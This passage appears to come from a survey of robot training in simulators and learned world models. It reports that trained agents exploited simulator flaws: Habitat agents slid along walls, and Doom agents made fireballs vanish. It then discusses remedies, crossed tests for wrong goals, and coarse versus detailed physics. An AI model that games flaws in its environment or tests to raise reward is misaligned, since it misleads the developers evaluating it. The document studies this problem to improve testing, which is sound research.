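An agent can learn to use an error if the error raises its reward. Kadian and colleagues found a clear example in the simulator Habitat, where an agent that walked into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many video games let characters slide this way because it makes them easier to steer. Agents trained in Habitat learned to slide around obstacles, but a real robot stopped when it touched a wall. The program measured each step as a straight line, so a sliding agent's path could seem to cut through a wall and come out shorter than the shortest possible route.

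To measure the effect, the researchers scanned a laboratory room and ran nine policies 405 times in the room and 405 times in the scanned copy. Path efficiency, in the table below, combines success with how direct the route was.

| Agreement between copy and real room | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
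| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With sliding turned on, nearly every policy seemed close to perfect in simulation, so simulated success rates were almost useless for predicting how the real robot would perform. The researchers tried 22 combinations of settings for sliding and random movement errors. The best combination, like the original test, had no movement errors, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding. However, the researchers used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to measure the agreement between simulation and reality, so the final correlations may be somewhat too high.

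Three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. In scans of other buildings, turning it off cut their average path efficiency from 0.61 to 0.34, while that of the other six fell from 0.63 to 0.46. In the real laboratory, the three averaged 0.61 and the other six 0.55, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The comparison is rough because the two groups also trained with different amounts of random movement error. At least in that room, the exploit seems to have distorted the simulated test more than it hurt the robot's performance.

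Agents can exploit other flaws in learned worlds. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small network on 10,000 episodes of random play to imitate a scene from the game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs fade away in mid-air, neither of which works in the real game.

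The researchers made such flaws harder to exploit by using a setting called temperature to add randomness to the imitation. Scores are the average number of time steps the agent survived, with a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature in training | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

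An agent that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the agents with near-perfect scores in the imitation had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the setting with the least randomness, the monsters never shot fireballs, whatever the agent did. More randomness made them shoot again and made any single flaw harder for the agent to rely on, but too much made the imitation too hard to learn from. The agent could also read the imitation's internal memory, which made flaws easier to find than they would be for a robot that sees only camera images.

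The navigating agents still headed for the right place and the Doom agent still tried to survive, so neither example is goal misgeneralization, but their methods depended on false physics. A flaw can also reward a wrong goal, as when dirt in OmniGibson vanishes though a robot has only tapped a pan.

### Training robot policies inside learned worlds

Practice in Ctrl-World greatly improved π0.5, so World Labs goes too far in arguing that the output of models built for visual plausibility can't be trusted to train a robot. But people had picked out the successful attempts in Ctrl-World, and reinforcement learning usually has no such check. The 2026 survey *World Model for Robot Learning* credits systems including World-Env and VLA-RFT (both 2025) with establishing the basic method, in which a learned model predicts what the robot's actions would do, a reward model scores the result, and the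 policy learns from the scores.

Here, too, policies can learn from false successes, because errors in the learned world can produce imagined successes that fail on a real robot (*WoVR+*, 2026). Prediction errors tend to grow during training as the changing policy makes movements the world model has not learned from (*WoVR*, 2026). *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that errors also compound along whatever paths the policy chooses, since each prediction builds on the one before. Randomness helped in Doom, but it can hurt here if it is in the wrong place. According to *WoVR+*, overly random exploration makes the robot's movements jerky and the predictions less reliable.

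One remedy is to keep improving the world model while the policy trains. *WoVR* does this in repeated rounds, and World-VLA-Loop, another system in the video survey, feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the model. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that robots should act in the real world only occasionally, and that developers should use the resulting data to correct both the world model and the policy.

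Developers can also give the model more information to constrain its predictions. *WoVR+* bases its predictions on 3D geometry, covers several camera views and predicts the robot's sensor readings of its own body.

Another approach is to give imagined attempts less influence on the policy when they look unreliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates each attempt's reliability from signs such as inconsistent depth or an arm that strays from its expected path. This improved results on LIBERO, but the paper acknowledges that these hand-picked signs may miss some kinds of error. For example, a glass that changes smoothly into a mug could keep a consistent depth throughout.

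Like plausibility checks, discounting could weaken the protection against wrong goals, because it is likely to reduce the weight of unusual scenes the most. Suppose 5% of imagined attempts take place in distinguishing scenes. If those attempts get an average weight of 0.2 and all others 0.9, their share of the training falls to about 1.2%. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

Physical errors can also distort the regret estimate from the maze games, because it relies on the agent's best score so far. One success that only a glitch made possible is enough to make a scene look valuable, and the agent may then practise there repeatedly, trying to reproduce it.

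### False alarms and missed wrong goals

In a crossed test, a physical error can mislead the tester in two ways. The mug is on the windowsill again, and a glass is by the sink.

| | Test finds no wrong goal | Test finds a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot pursues the mug | Correct result | False alarm: an invisible obstacle blocks the windowsill, and the arm ends up touching the glass |
| Robot pursues whatever is by the sink | Missed wrong goal: the glass turns into a mug as the robot lifts it | Correct result |

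A false alarm wastes effort because developers collect new training data for a problem the robot doesn't have. Failing to detect a wrong goal is worse, because the robot may still have that goal when it goes into people's homes. If the same physical error occurs in training, it also rewards the wrong behaviour.

Testers can estimate how often each mistake happens. Let $s$ be the robot's true shortcut rate, $f$ the share of correct attempts that the test records as shortcuts, and $h$ the share of shortcuts that it fails to record. The measured rate is then

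$$m=s(1-h)+(1-s)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{m-f}{1-f-h}$$

The tester can estimate $f$ and $h$ by running two scripted robots, one that always goes for the mug and one that always goes for the glass. Suppose the test wrongly records a shortcut in 5% of the first robot's trials and records only 60% of the second robot's shortcuts. Then $f$ is 0.05 and $h$ is 0.4, and a policy with a measured shortcut rate of 21.5% has a true rate of about 30%. When $f$ and $h$ add up to nearly 1, the measured rate barely depends on the true rate. In a learned video world, the tester could replay movements recorded from real arms that took the mug or the glass.

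This correction assumes that the world's errors affect the policy as often as they affect the scripted robots. A policy trained in the same world may have learned to exploit those errors, as the sliding agents did. Running the crossed test in a second physics engine would help catch this, because a trick that depends on one engine's flaw should stop working in the other.

How accurate the physics has to be depends on what the tester wants to know.

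| Question about the robot | What the world has to get right |
|---|---|
| Does it reach for the mug or the glass? | Where things are and what they look like |
| Does it go around the table or try to go through it? | Free space and what happens on contact |
| Does it choose the full mug or just the red one? | Weight |
| Does it put the mug somewhere stable or just somewhere white? | Friction and balance |

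Rough physics does the least harm when the test is whether the robot chooses the mug or the glass, which is consistent with the results from Ctrl-World. Even this test fails if the world changes what the robot sees, as in the pool table example.

Physical errors matter much more in tests of weight. Suppose all the full mugs in training were red. The crossed test offers a full blue mug and an empty red one, and a careful robot would have to lift both to tell which is full. If the simulator gives both mugs the same mass, the robot can't tell and may choose the red one half the time. The tester would then record a shortcut rate of 50%, even though the robot wasn't relying on color. Tests of stability have a similar problem, and the low mechanics scores in PVBench suggest that current video models are not ready for either kind of test.

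### Where rough physics is good enough

More detailed physics can make training worse. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) used two simulations, one detailed and one coarse, to train policies that guide four-legged robots to a given point in a building. The detailed simulation calculated the forces in the legs 240 times a second. The coarse one left out the legs and, once a second, moved the robot to where its commanded speed would take it. The researchers tested the policies on a real Spot robot, which comes with its own walking software.

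Policies trained in the coarse simulation succeeded in all 15 real attempts. Those trained in the detailed simulation succeeded in 40% of attempts with one simulator and about two thirds with the other. Each figure comes from five routes in one lobby, but the gap is large.

The researchers give two reasons. The coarse simulation ran so much faster that policies got ten times as much practice in less than half the time. Also, Spot's walking software is secret, so the researchers had to substitute another controller in the detailed simulation, and policies adapted to details that didn't match the real robot.

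Although coarse, the simulation didn't let the robot slide along walls. If a movement would have ended in a collision, the robot stayed where it was. This fits well with Kadian and colleagues' results, in which a wrong rule about walls gave the policy a shortcut. Leaving out the robot's legs created nothing for the policy to exploit.

Truong and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that a robot can do with high-level commands, such as navigating, or picking up and placing objects with a reliable controller. They agree that walking controllers and dexterous handling need accurate physics. More recent work with robot arms suggests that ordinary tabletop tasks fall between these two groups in how accurate the physics must be. In Jain and colleagues' captured scenes, moderate errors in mass and friction distorted the ranking of policies less than small visual differences did.

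Random variation can often replace accuracy in training. If a simulator varies the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9, and a robot that presses with 4 newtons can lift the stoneware mug at every setting, nobody has to know the true value. But the true value has to lie within the range, and the same grip fails on a wet mug with a coefficient of 0.2. Ye and colleagues mention methods that learn the range or adjust it during training. None of these techniques corrects a wrong physical rule. If simulated dirt vanishes at a touch, it will vanish at every level of friction.

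Adding random movement errors to a simulator can improve training but make tests less accurate. Kadian and colleagues trained some policies with these errors at full strength and others at half strength. The full-strength policies did better in the real room with all three types of visual input. With a depth camera, for example, their path efficiency was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the half-strength policies. But simulated test results agreed best with real ones when the simulated test had no such errors, probably because the assumed errors didn't match the real robot's. It is safer to measure the robot's errors first. Truong and colleagues recorded 6,000 of Spot's deviations from its commands and used them in training, which raised path efficiency in the real lobby from about 83% to 89%.
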